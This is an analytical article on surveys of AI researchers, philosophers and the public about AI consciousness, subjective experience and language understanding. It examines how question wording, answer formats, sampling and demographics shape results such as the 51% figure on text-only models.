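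The ratings cover models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but not later models trained to reason at length before answering. An August 2026 article in *The Economist* used a newer version of the model with updated data.

Shiller and colleagues trust comparisons between systems more than the percentages themselves. The evidence against consciousness was much weaker for the language models than for ELIZA, which picked out keywords and replied from a script. Chickens scored higher than language models on 11 of the 13 stances. The exceptions were the stances based on complex cognition and on seeming like a person, which both count abilities that chatbots display in conversation as signs of consciousness. Seth and colleagues think those abilities mislead people about chatbots, so they would give these two stances little weight.

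## Experts and the public compared

The only large survey to put the same questions to experts and the public was conducted in 2024. AI researchers and US adults gave similar estimates of the chance that AI has experiences. The public was readier than the researchers to call AI intelligent, but also readier to say that it will never feel anything. These results give little support to the view, often assumed by writers on machine consciousness, that experts attribute less to AI than ordinary people do. In a 2024 press release quoted by Futurism, for example, the psychologist Clara Colombatto said that most experts deny that current AI could be conscious, but that "for most of the general public, AI consciousness is already a reality".

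### One survey of both groups

Dreksler and colleagues ran the survey for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* from 8 to 30 May 2024. They emailed a random selection of people who had published in 2022 at leading machine-learning conferences or in a leading journal. The invitation reached 9,407 people, and 582 of them (6.2%) answered at least the first question.

That response rate is nearly as low as the NLP survey's, but self-selection is probably a smaller problem here. The emails said only that the survey was related to AI, and respondents received the equivalent of $50, so people with strong views about conscious machines had no special reason to accept. However, 80 of the 582 left before the end, and people with strong views may have been more likely to finish.

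The public sample came from Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants, with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. Of the 838 people who began, 12 failed an attention check and one left before reaching it. An earlier version of the paper counted all 838, while the revised version uses the remaining 825.

The researchers know how AI systems work, but few specialise in consciousness, and they seem to accept this limit. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whose expertise matters for deciding whether an AI system has experiences, 77% of the researchers rated technical AI experts as very or extremely important, and 75% said the same of neuroscientists and psychologists. The public gave similar ratings.

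Both groups read the same definition of subjective experience, "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", which covered seeing, hearing, and feeling pleasure and pain.

### Now, later or never

About half the respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience existed in 2024, and that one would exist in 2034 and in 2100. The others were given a probability and supplied the year. Everyone also estimated the probability that no such system will ever exist. In the table, the middle half is the range of answers left after removing the lowest and highest quarters.

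| Forecast | Group | Median | Mean | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists in 2024 | Researchers | 1% | 12% | 0–10% |
| | Public | 5% | 16% | 0–25% |
| Exists in 2034 | Researchers | 25% | 34% | 5–60% |
| | Public | 30% | 36% | 7–60% |
| Exists in 2100 | Researchers | 70% | 61% | 30–95% |
| | Public | 60% | 58% | 24–95% |
| Will never exist | Researchers | 10% | 29% | 1–50% |
| | Public | 25% | 37% | 3–70% |

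For 2024, the means are far above the medians because a minority in each group gave high figures. Among the researchers, the lowest quarter of answers were all 0%, the next quarter were at most 1% and the next at most 10%. Together, these three quarters contributed less than 3 points to the mean of about 12.5%, so the remaining quarter must have averaged at least 39%. The same calculation for the public gives at least 35%.

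The typical researcher came close to ruling out subjective experience in the AI of 2024, but a sizeable minority considered it a serious possibility. This is consistent with answers to an earlier question that used a shorter definition, where 17% of researchers and 18% of the public said that some AI system was already more likely than not to have subjective experience. A few of the high estimates may have come from people who had no idea and entered a number near 50%. On average, both groups were only somewhat confident in their forecasts.

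The public's estimates of the chance that AI already had experiences in 2024 were slightly higher than the researchers', but Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference for any of the three dates after correcting for multiple comparisons. The public's mean estimate of the chance that AI will never have experiences was significantly higher, by 8 points.

Members of the public who doubted that conscious AI would exist by 2100 mostly doubted that it would ever exist. The public's mean estimates for "exists in 2100" and "will never exist" add up to about 95% (means, unlike medians, can be added). That leaves only about 5 points for a first conscious AI after 2100, compared with about 10 for the researchers.

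### Intelligence, perception and feeling

Before the forecasts, Dreksler and colleagues listed eight mental capacities, each with a one-line definition. For each, respondents chose the earliest date at which some AI system would be more likely than not to have it: 2024, 2034, 2100 or later, or never.

| Capacity | Already in 2024: researchers | Already in 2024: public | Never: researchers | Never: public |
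|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness | 41% | 25% | 2% | 18% |
| Motivation and action | 26% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
| Pleasure and pain | 11% | 6% | 21% | 47% |
| Free will | 10% | 10% | 25% | 35% |
| Self-awareness | 8% | 11% | 14% | 31% |
| Emotions | 6% | 5% | 26% | 52% |

Intelligence is the only capacity that the public was much more willing than the researchers to attribute to existing AI. The gap is 19 points, with a margin of sampling error of about 5. The researchers were much more willing to attribute perception and motivation, and somewhat more willing to attribute pleasure and pain. For the other four capacities, the groups were within 3 points of each other.

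The definitions may explain some of this. Intelligence meant being able to achieve goals "in a wide variety of environments", and researchers who have watched models fail on unfamiliar problems may have doubted that the models' range was wide enough. Perception meant perceiving and being aware of the world. An engineer might count a program that recognises objects in a camera feed, whereas other people may have taken "aware" to mean conscious.

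The differences in the last two columns are harder to explain by definitions, because the public answered "never" more often than researchers for all eight capacities. About half the public thought AI will never have emotions, twice the share of researchers who thought so.

The public also includes more in the meaning of "consciousness". A random third of respondents were asked which of the eight capacities consciousness requires, and 61% of the public included emotions, compared with 36% of the researchers. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires emotions and that machines can never have them will deny that a machine can be conscious. If a survey asks both groups about "consciousness" without defining it, their answers may therefore reflect a disagreement about the word as well as one about machines.

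### Which jobs would take experience

The two groups differed most on what AI could do without subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues gave just over half of each group a list of 13 tasks and asked which ones an AI system would need subjective experience to do at least as well as a skilled human.

| Task | Requires experience: researchers | Requires experience: public |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 43% | 68% |
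| Act as a fair judge | 33% | 61% |
| Write a book that captures the human condition | 34% | 56% |
| Make a film that moves you | 30% | 51% |
| Compose music that evokes specific emotions | 27% | 46% |
| Teach | 23% | 38% |
| Help run a political campaign | 20% | 33% |
| Develop a major scientific theory | 25% | 31% |
| Pass for human in an online chat | 21% | 31% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 19% | 27% |
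| Write a best-selling novel | 16% | 26% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 13% | 24% |
| Accumulate vast wealth | 10% | 20% |

Most of the public thought that therapists, judges and writers of complex books need experience. Only 51% thought so for making a moving film, which is too close to an even split to count as a majority. No task reached a majority among the researchers. Therapy came closest, with 46% of those who took a side saying it needs experience and 54% saying it doesn't. The research community as a whole could easily be evenly split on therapy.

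For a song, a book and a film, the list of tasks included one version that sells well and one that moves its audience. Both groups thought it easier to produce a hit without feelings than to move someone, but the difference was much larger among the public. The public's figure was 22 to 31 points higher for the version that moves its audience, while the researchers' was only 10 to 18 points higher.

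These answers affect what a person can conclude from an AI's performance. Suppose an AI system counsels patients as well as a good human therapist. Someone who thinks such work requires subjective experience must either accept that the system has it or deny that its counselling is really as good. Someone who thinks the work can be done without experience can accept that the counselling is excellent and conclude nothing about the system's inner life. Improvements in AI should therefore give the public more reason to see minds in machines than they give researchers.

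The researchers' median forecast still rises steeply, from 1% in 2024 to 70% in 2100. Few of them thought that the listed tasks require experience, so they must mostly have had other reasons for expecting AI systems to have it, perhaps because they think future systems will work more like brains.

Some people who think that a task requires experience do not conclude that AI has experiences, even when AI seems able to do the task. Nearly a third of the public said that passing for human in an online chat takes experience, and chatbots in 2024 could already hold fluent conversations. Yet only 18% thought that AI was already more likely than not to have experiences. Some of the others may have felt that they could still spot a chatbot, and some may have taken the question to be about who *should* do a job. For example, a person might say that a judge needs feelings because she would not want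 to be sentenced by something that has none, even if its sentences were fair.

The public also gave more weight to AI systems' statements about themselves. Among the public, 48% rated these statements "very" or "extremely important" in deciding whether a system has experiences, compared with 34% of the researchers. Researchers know that developers can train a model to claim or deny an inner life, which may be one reason for the difference.

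### What the 67% for ChatGPT means

Colombatto's remark about the public came from a study of 300 people in the United States. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked them to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly has no experiences) to 100 (clearly has them). According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% attributed some possibility of consciousness to it and 33% attributed none.

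That article's headline overstates the finding, as does the claim that AI consciousness is "already a reality" for most people. The 67% includes everyone who did not completely deny that ChatGPT is conscious. A person who chose 5 out of 100 almost certainly doubts that it is, but still counts towards the majority.

By the same standard, at least half of the AI researchers also attribute some possibility of experience to existing AI, since their median estimate for 2024 was 1% and any figure above zero counts. Rating ChatGPT is not quite the same as estimating the probability that some AI system has experiences, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. But the 67% does not show that the public disagrees with experts, because so many experts meet the same standard.

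The result itself seems solid. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* used the same scale with 1,736 people in Poland, and 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. Older and more educated respondents were slightly more sceptical.

#### Does using a chatbot make it seem conscious?

Colombatto and Fleming also found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Long conversations might make a chatbot seem conscious, or people who already think it is conscious might enjoy talking to it more. A single survey cannot show which comes first.

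Dreksler and colleagues found a similar link among researchers. Those who used generative AI more than once a day gave 2043 as their median year for a 50% chance of AI having subjective experience. Researchers who had tried it once or twice and stopped gave 2088, though there were only 27 of them. How often members of the public used AI had no significant effect on their forecasts.

About 34% of AI researchers used generative AI more than once a day, compared with 7% of the public, yet the researchers' estimates of whether AI had experience in 2024 were no higher than the public's. This suggests that use alone does not make AI seem conscious, although knowing how the systems work may offset the effect of talking to them so often.

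### US adults from 2021 to 2024

The Sentience Institute, which studies how people think about the minds of machines and animals, has repeatedly asked US adults whether any AI is already sentient. In 2021, the first year of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, 18% said yes. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 20% said yes in 2023.

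The third wave followed in November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 17% of 1,099 adults thought sentient AI existed, 45% thought it did not and 38% were not sure. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a further wave in 2025.

The "not sure" option helps explain the gap between this 17% and Colombatto and Fleming's 67%. Someone unsure whether AI is sentient would probably choose a rating above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100. Adding the 38% who were unsure to the 17% gives 55% who did not say no, which is much closer to 67%. A survey can therefore report that either a sixth of Americans or most of them believe AI is conscious, depending on how it counts undecided people.

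Belief in sentient AI hardly changed between the first two waves, in 2021 and 2023, although ChatGPT was released between them, in November 2022. But adults attributed more mental abilities to existing AI in 2023 than in 2021, such as the capacity to think analytically, according to the Sentience Institute's report on the 2023 wave. This fits the answers Dreksler and colleagues received a year later, when most of the public called AI intelligent but few thought it could feel.

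#### How typical is a Prolific sample?

The 2024 wave also tests the public half of the Dreksler survey, because the institute put its questions to a second sample of 1,510 people from Prolific. Only 11% of them thought that sentient AI existed, and 64% thought it did not. The main sample matched the census more closely. The Prolific respondents were more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI. For example, 64% had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the main sample.

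Dreksler and colleagues' public sample may therefore have been more sceptical about current AI than Americans in general. A more typical sample might have put the chance for 2024 somewhat above 5%, which would have widened the gap between the public and the researchers. This is the best reason to think the common view of experts and the public is partly right. It is less clear that the gap over "never" would change, since 25% of each sample thought sentient AI is impossible.

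Correcting for the difference would be difficult, because adjusting for exposure to AI would make the unexplained gap larger. In the AIMS data, people with more exposure tended to attribute more of a mind to AI, but the Prolific sample had more exposure and attributed less. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that factors they did not measure account for most of the difference.

### Comparisons that mix different questions

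AI researchers seem to share Colombatto's view of the public. Dreksler and colleagues asked some respondents to guess each group's median forecast of the chance of conscious AI by 2034. On average, researchers guessed 44% for researchers and 53% for the public, while the public guessed 48% for researchers and 44% for the public. The actual medians were 25% for researchers and 30% for the public, so both groups greatly overestimated both forecasts.

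When Dreksler and colleagues gave the public the same question as AI researchers, both groups' median year for a 50% chance of AI experience was 2050. Comparing answers to different questions can make the public look far more credulous than it is. In the 2023 AIMS survey, the public's median guess was that AI would be sentient in five years, but the question was how many years from now AI "will be sentient", which encourages even people who doubt that it will happen to give a date.

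The same thing happens with intelligence. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, 29% of researchers agreed that current language models are intelligent, while 59% of the public in the Dreksler survey said the same of AI. That is a gap of 30 points, compared with 19 between researchers and the public within the Dreksler survey. The other 11 points could come from differences in the definition of intelligence, the range of systems in question or the kinds of researchers who took part.

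Colombatto may have been thinking of experts on consciousness rather than AI researchers, and consciousness experts may well be more sceptical than the public about existing systems. In 2020, only 3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that current AI was conscious, while in 2024, 17% of US adults thought sentient AI existed. But ChatGPT was released in the four years between those surveys. Nobody seems to have asked consciousness researchers and the public the same question about the same systems.

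There is even less evidence for comparing experts with the public on understanding, because none of these surveys included a question about understanding language that was worded the same for both groups. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked people how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, including knowing, reasoning and planning, but not understanding. Understanding is also missing from Dreksler and colleagues' eight capacities. Loakman and Lin polled both practitioners and the public, but about thought and consciousness.

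The results on intelligence are the nearest substitute, and they suggest that the public might be more willing than researchers to say that a chatbot understands. But a person could think that AI achieves goals in many environments without thinking that it understands what people say to it. The statement put to NLP researchers would also be hard to use unchanged in a survey of the public, because many people would first need to be told what it means to train a model on text alone.

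## How question wording changes experts' answers

About a third of the computer scientists surveyed by Fierro and colleagues said that language models know things, but more than half of the same group said that models could know things in theory. Small differences in wording can turn a minority into a majority, so interpreting a survey requires knowing its exact questions and answer options.

### What exists and what is possible

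Several teams have asked the same people one question about the systems that existed at the time and another about what a system could do or what future systems will do. The second question got more support every time.

| Claim | Respondents | Now | Possible or future | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models know things (Fierro and colleagues) | Philosophers | 11% | 24% (in theory) | +13 |
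| | Computer scientists | 34% | 55% (in theory) | +21 |
| Systems based on language models are intelligent (Højer and colleagues) | Researchers in several fields | 29% | 40% (future systems based on similar technology) | +11 |
| Some AI systems are conscious (PhilPapers) | Philosophers | 3% | 39% (future systems) | +36 |
| Some AI system is more likely than not to have subjective experience (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*) | AI researchers | 17% | 88% (at some point) | +71 |
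| Median probability that an AI system with subjective experience exists (same survey) | AI researchers | 1% | 70% (by 2100) | +69 |
| A text-only model understands language (Michael and colleagues) | NLP researchers | Not asked | 51% (could) | Unknown |

The shifts are smallest, at 11 to 21 points, where the possibility question was about language models or similar technology. They are much larger where it covered any future AI, including designs nobody has thought of yet. The surveys also differ in other ways, but this pattern makes sense because a philosopher who thinks language models won't lead to consciousness can still expect some other kind of machine to be conscious.

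When a change in wording leads fewer experts to answer "no", the share answering "yes" may rise by a smaller amount. Among the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey, 82% rejected consciousness in current AI, but only 27% rejected it in future AI. Acceptance was about 36 points higher for future AI, and the share taking neither side was about 20 points higher. The philosophers surveyed by Fierro and colleagues show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with "no" falling by 21 points and "yes" rising by 13.

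Højer and colleagues gave respondents no neutral option, but some were less firm about future systems than current ones. Strong disagreement fell from 31% for current systems to 16% for future ones, while ordinary disagreement rose from 40% to 44%. The team suggests that some people may have been unwilling to commit to a prediction.

The NLP researchers answered only a question about what is possible, but people often quote their 51% as if it were about existing models. The mistake begins in the survey's abstract, where Michael and colleagues write that respondents were evenly split on "whether language models understand language". Their introduction lists "Do language models understand language?" and "Will they ever?" as separate questions, and the statement about text-only models was much closer to the second. Højer and colleagues describe the 2022 question as whether text-only models "could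 be said to" understand language, which keeps the word "could" but makes the question sound like one about how to describe existing models.

Anyone who thinks an existing text-only model understands language must also think a text-only model could understand it. If respondents were consistent, at most 51% thought that GPT-3 understood language, and the shifts in the table suggest that the share was well below that.

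### The qualifiers in the 2022 statement

The NLP researchers judged whether "some" text-only model, "given enough data and computational resources", "could" understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Each of these qualifications makes the statement easier to agree with.

The word "some" in the survey statement means that a single model is enough to make it true. A researcher who expected every model built like GPT-3 to fail to understand language, but thought that someone might invent a better design, should have agreed with it.

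The word "could" covers models that may never be built. A researcher might think that developers will lose interest in text-only models because multimodal ones are more useful. She should still have agreed if she thought a text-only model would understand language if someone built it.

The phrase "given enough data and computational resources" sets no practical limit on either, so even someone who thought a model would need a thousand times more text than people have ever written to understand language should have agreed with the statement. The survey's statement about scaling was stricter because it allowed only resources that could exist this century.

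The phrase "in some non-trivial sense" lets respondents choose the sense, and the survey did not specify what would be too trivial to count. Suppose a model reads that Ann sold Bob her car and reliably infers that Bob now owns it. A researcher might count this as non-trivial understanding and still think that the model, which has never seen a car, understands much less than a person does.

The phrase "trained only on text" lowers agreement because it excludes models that also learn from images or sensors. When the survey replaced it with a description of a multimodal model and left the rest of the statement almost unchanged, agreement rose from 51% to 67%. This is the survey's best measure of how much one phrase affects agreement, although the replacement also changed the kind of model in question.

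A respondent could agree with the original statement and consistently reject both of these stricter ones:

- The best text-only model that exists today understands natural language in some non-trivial sense.
- Some text-only model, given enough data and computing power, could understand language as fully as a fluent human speaker does.

A researcher might think that GPT-3 only matches patterns, but expect that a better text-only model could learn how words relate to one another. She might also believe that nothing can fully understand the word "red" without having seen colours. She would agree with the original statement and reject both of the others. The survey doesn't show how many of the 51% shared her views.

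Other answers in the same survey suggest that many respondents read carefully, though they may not have weighed every qualifier. Two statements predicted an "NLP winter", a fall of at least half in the field's funding and job opportunities, and differed only in whether it would come within 10 years or 30. Of the respondents, 30% agreed with the 10-year version and 62% with the 30-year version.

Respondents also noticed strong wording. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that the comparison with nuclear war was far too strong and that they would have accepted a milder version. Michael and colleagues conclude that more than 36% of respondents were seriously concerned about harm from AI. However, "all-out nuclear war" is much harder to overlook than "some", and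 the two predictions of a winter appeared close together, which made their difference obvious. The statement about text-only models had no present-tense version beside it to draw attention to the word "could".

### Whether to define the terms

Michael and colleagues told respondents to use "understand" as they thought the field should use it. This was reasonable because the survey was partly meant to find out what authors can take for granted when they write for other NLP researchers. An author needs to know if half her readers will reject the premise that language models can understand language, whether they disagree with her about what the models can do or about what "understand" means.

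Two researchers might expect the same abilities from future text-only models and still give opposite answers, because one of them reserves "understand" for beings with senses. Nobody can tell from their answers whether they disagree about the models' abilities or about the meaning of the word.

When a survey leaves a term undefined, outsiders can also easily misread the result. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how NLP researchers can communicate better with journalists, warns that the field and the public use words for mental abilities differently. Most people would accept that a person must understand a text to predict how it continues, but NLP researchers disagree about whether a language model must. Researchers have long used some of these words as technical terms, without taking them to imply a mind. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for using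 "wishful mnemonics", names such as "understand" that credit a program with the ability its author hopes it has. A newspaper reader who learns that 51% of experts think a model could understand language will probably assume the everyday meaning, which may not be what the experts meant.

A word left undefined can also affect answers. Some respondents objected to the statement about catastrophe because it mentioned "decisions" made by AI. They argued that AI systems do not really decide anything, since people choose the training data, the design and where to use the system. A respondent could therefore be very worried about AI and still disagree with the statement because of that word.

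Dreksler and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave everyone the same definition of subjective experience, which respondents could reread by hovering over the term wherever it appeared. This makes it much more likely that AI researchers and the public were judging the same claim, and it helps people who have never thought about the subject. A definition of "understanding" would be harder to agree on. For example, one that required a connection to things in the world would favour Bender and Koller's side from the start.

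Giving respondents a definition also doesn't guarantee that they will use it. Before the main questions, respondents had seen only a one-line definition of subjective experience. At that point, just 53% of the AI researchers and 51% of the public said that consciousness requires subjective experience, though many philosophers think the two are the same. The team suggests that respondents may have had a different idea of consciousness, that the short definition may not have conveyed the philosophical one, or that people may not have thought about it long enough.

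#### Experience and suffering

The examples in a definition can also affect answers. In the main part of the survey, the definition of subjective experience mentioned seeing and hearing as well as pleasure and pain. When the team asked AI researchers near the end about AI systems able to experience pain and suffering, the researchers gave lower estimates.

| Chance that such a system exists | With subjective experience: median (mean) | Able to suffer: median (mean) |
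|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% (12%) | 0% (5%) |
| By 2100 | 70% (61%) | 40% (41%) |

Dreksler and colleagues take this as a sign that emphasising suffering or emotion makes people more sceptical. But some of the difference is to be expected, because a system that could see but not feel pain would have subjective experience without being able to suffer.

Another pair of answers is better evidence that the word "suffering" itself affects responses. When asked whether AI that can suffer could become a reality, 33% of the researchers said no. Earlier in the survey, only 21% had said that AI will never be more likely than not to have "valenced experience", meaning pleasant or unpleasant states. The question about suffering should have been easier to say yes to in one respect, since it was about what *could* happen. Few people can think that AI might feel pleasure but could never feel pain, so the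 wording probably accounts for part of the gap. Some of the gap may come from asking one question at the start of a half-hour survey and the other at the end.

### Answer formats

Surveys also differ in which answers they allow and how they count them. Michael and colleagues calculated percentages only from people who took a side. PhilPapers left out people who skipped a question or did not know the issue well enough, but it counted answers such as "undecided" and "too unclear". Fierro and colleagues counted such answers too. The table gives the share who said yes with and without these answers counted, and the difference can be large.

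| Claim | Group | Share of all counted answers | Share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models know things now | Philosophers | 11% | 17% |
| | Computer scientists | 34% | 52% |
| Language models could know things in theory | Philosophers | 24% | 42% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 72% |
| Some future AI systems will be conscious | Philosophers | 39% | 59% |

The share of computer scientists who thought that language models know things now depends on which answers are counted. It was half under the NLP survey's rule and a third under the rule that Fierro and colleagues used. Neither rule is wrong. It makes sense to leave out people who know too little to have a view, but less sense to leave out people who have thought hard about a question and concluded that it has no clear answer.

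The same choice affects the 51% figure. At least about 3% of respondents called the text-only statement ill-posed, and others may have opted out for different reasons. Counting just that 3% lowers agreement from 51% to a little over 49%, so the narrow majority for machine understanding probably exists only among respondents who took a side.

Forcing respondents to choose a side adds many weak opinions to the total. Among those who took a side, 30% expected an NLP winter within 10 years, but only 7% chose "agree" rather than "weakly agree". Some respondents to Højer and colleagues' four-point questions complained that the options were too forced and that intelligence is a matter of degree. Højer and colleagues also used tick-boxes, where an empty box could mean either disagreement or uncertainty.

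#### One forecast, two very different answers

Dreksler and colleagues' survey shows how much question format can matter even when the respondents and topic stay the same. Early on, 59% of AI researchers chose 2024 or 2034, rather than "2100 or later" or "never", as the earliest date when some AI system would be more likely than not to have subjective experience.

Later in the survey, about half the researchers estimated the probability that such a system will exist in 2034. Their median was 25%, but it would have been above 50% if 59% of them still thought this more likely than not. The other researchers wrote in the year when the probability would reach 50%, and their median was 2050.

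The most likely cause is the gap in the original options. A researcher who expected conscious AI in 2050 had to choose between 2034 and "2100 or later". Strictly, she should have chosen the later option, because she did not expect conscious AI by 2034, but 2034 is closer to 2050. The public's answers contain the same contradiction, with 54% choosing 2024 or 2034 but a median probability for 2034 of 30%. The longer definition of subjective experience, which respondents saw between the two questions, may also have changed some answers.

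Anyone quoting this survey could report either that most AI researchers expect AI with experiences by 2034 or that they typically give it a one-in-four chance. The second figure is more trustworthy because respondents could enter any percentage.

### What randomised comparisons show

Most of the comparisons so far don't cleanly isolate the effect of wording. Some are between different people surveyed in different years. In others, the same people answered both versions, and they may have tried to be consistent or, having just said no about present systems, felt invited to answer differently about future ones. The best way to isolate the effect is to give each respondent one version at random and compare the groups.

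Dreksler and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to make their forecasts by giving either probabilities for fixed dates or the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. To compare the answers, the team fitted a curve through each person's three points and found the year in which it reached 50%. These years did not differ significantly between the two versions of the question (*p* = 0.88).

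This is reassuring about the 50% point, but the test did not cover the rest of the curve. The table gives AI researchers' median probability in selected years, taken from the fitted curves.

| Year | Researchers asked for probabilities | Researchers asked for years |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2034 | 30% | 12% |
| 2050 | 49% | 50% |
| 2100 | 71% | 90% |

(The 30% for 2034 is higher than the 25% in the raw answers, probably because the team had to leave out people whose answers no curve would fit.)

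The two versions produced similar forecasts in the middle of the range but different ones at both ends. One reason is that people asked to give years could not answer "never". Someone who thought AI would never have experiences could enter 0% for every date in one version, but in the other had to make up a year when this would be 90% likely. Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made the forecasts in that version earlier and less reliable. For the near future, asking about 2024 may have encouraged people to enter a small chance, whereas those asked when the chance would reach 10% typically answered 2030.

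The format also affected how accurately researchers guessed their colleagues' views. Those who gave probabilities typically guessed that their colleagues' median for 2034 would be 50%, twice the true figure, while those who gave years typically guessed 2050 for the 50% point, which was correct. So the finding that AI researchers overestimate their colleagues' belief in conscious AI holds only for the version that asked for probabilities.

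#### Tasks and occupations

The best-known wording effect in surveys of AI researchers concerns automation rather than understanding. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). Some respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when machines could do the same for every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

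An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date experts gave for occupations should therefore be no later than the date they gave for tasks, but it was 69 years later. In the project's 2022 survey the gap was 104 years, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

The two questions differed in more than their definitions. Respondents who forecast the automation of all occupations had just made forecasts for particular occupations, which may have reminded them of jobs that are hard to automate. Even so, the gap is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks experts about an unfamiliar possibility in only one way. Progress in AI since 2023 has made both dates poor guides to what researchers now expect, but it is no reason to think the wording effect has gone away.

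#### Consciousness or sentience

Dreksler and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a randomised test of mental terms in these expert surveys. They randomly assigned each respondent the word "consciousness", "sentience" or "agency" and asked which of the survey's eight mental capacities it requires. The table shows some of the AI researchers' answers.

| Required capacity | Consciousness | Sentience | Agency |
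|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective experience | 53% | 55% | 27% |
| Emotions | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Self-awareness | 79% | 69% | 54% |
| Intelligence | 52% | 46% | 66% |

Philosophers often use "sentience" for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, so it is unsurprising that more researchers connected it with emotions. Responses for "consciousness" and "sentience" differed by about 11 or 12 points on both emotions and self-awareness, slightly more than sampling error would normally produce. A survey about "sentient AI" and one about "conscious AI" may therefore get different answers from people with the same views about machines. However, the experiment measured only what people take the words to mean, not whether changing the word changes how many people attribute the capacity to AI.

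None of the main expert surveys randomly varied the wording of a question about understanding. A future NLP survey could randomly give a third of its respondents the 2022 statement and each remaining third a different one of the two stricter versions. With 327 respondents, or 109 per group, a difference of about 13 points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. The survey would be too small to detect a shift of 11 points, as in Højer and colleagues' survey, but large enough to detect one of 21 points, as among Fierro and colleagues' computer scientists.

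## Field, career stage, country and gender

Researchers' answers to the same question also varied with where they lived, their gender and what they worked on. In the 2022 NLP survey, 61% of respondents in the United States thought that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of those in Europe. But opinion within each group was divided too, so a researcher's group helps only a little in predicting their answer.

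### Country and gender among NLP researchers

| Group | Respondents | Agreed that a text-only model could understand language |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 189 | 61% |
| Europe | About 75 | 31% |
| Men | 218 | 58% |
| Women | 81 | 37% |

The gap is 30 points between the United States and Europe and 21 points between men and women. Both gaps have a margin of sampling error of about 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain either one, but the gender gap could be anywhere from 9 to 33 points. Judging from the survey's totals, about 45% of the 60 or so respondents who lived elsewhere agreed, roughly midway between the Americans and the Europeans.

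Michael and colleagues do not explain why Americans were more optimistic. GPT-3 and PaLM both came from American companies, so respondents in the United States may have been more likely to work on such models or know people who did. Recruitment could also have contributed, because the team, most of whom worked in the United States, found some respondents through their own contacts. The American respondents may therefore have resembled the team's circle more than the Europeans did.

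The gender gap extends to other questions. Women were about half as likely as men to think that text-only benchmarks can measure understanding (21% against 43%). They were more likely to think that some important problems will require explicit linguistic structure (65% against 42%) and that the carbon footprint of training large models should be a major concern (78% against 51%). Across the whole sample, people who held the last two views tended to be more sceptical about text-only models. The gap on whether models understand may therefore reflect a difference in general outlook rather than anything specific to understanding. Subfield could partly explain that difference, if more women worked on linguistic analysis and more men on training large models.

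Country can explain only a small part of the gender gap. About 37% of respondents outside the United States agreed with the text-only statement, 24 points lower than in the United States. Country alone would produce the 21-point gap between men and women only if the share of US respondents were almost 90 points higher among the men. A more realistic difference of 20 points would account for about 5 points of the gap.

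### Disagreement within groups

Living in the United States had a correlation of +0.22 with agreement that a text-only model could understand language, and no other demographic group had a stronger correlation. Squaring that figure gives the share of the variation in ranked agreement that living in the United States accounted for, about 5%.

Guessing that every respondent answered "agree" would be right for 51% of them. Guessing "agree" for Americans and "disagree" for everyone else would be right for about 62%. Two respondents picked at random from the whole sample would give opposite answers 50% of the time, compared with 48% for two Americans and 43% for two Europeans.

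The correlation with gender was weaker than the one with country, even though men and women were 21 points apart, because women made up only a quarter of the sample. A group that small cannot account for much of the overall disagreement.

Career stage and job sector had no strong link with answers about understanding. Michael and colleagues list the ten strongest correlations between any group and any statement, the weakest of which is 0.19, and none links career stage or sector to the statements about understanding. This rules out only large differences. Faculty and senior managers, who were 41% of the sample, could have differed from everyone else by up to about 20 percentage points on the text-only statement without appearing on the list. For the 22% who worked in industry, the limit is about 25 points. Sector does appear on the list for a different statement, that private companies have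 too much influence on the field, which 82% of academics but only 58% of people in industry agreed with. The team also recorded respondents' subfields but left them out of these correlations.

### Reweighting the 51%

Although country says little about any one person's opinion, it can still change the overall result, because Americans made up 58% of the sample but only 35% of ACL's members. The published figure is an average of the two groups, weighted by their shares of the sample:

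0.58 × 61% + 0.42 × 37.2% ≈ 51%

(The 37.2% for respondents outside the United States is the figure that makes the total come to 51%.) Replacing the sample's shares with those of the ACL's membership gives

0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37.2% ≈ 45.5%

so a narrow majority for machine understanding becomes a minority. Treating Europe as a separate group, with 29% of members and 23% of respondents, gives about 46%, so the result hardly depends on lumping all the other countries together. With these figures, a group of researchers would reach 50% agreement only if Americans made up at least 54% of it.

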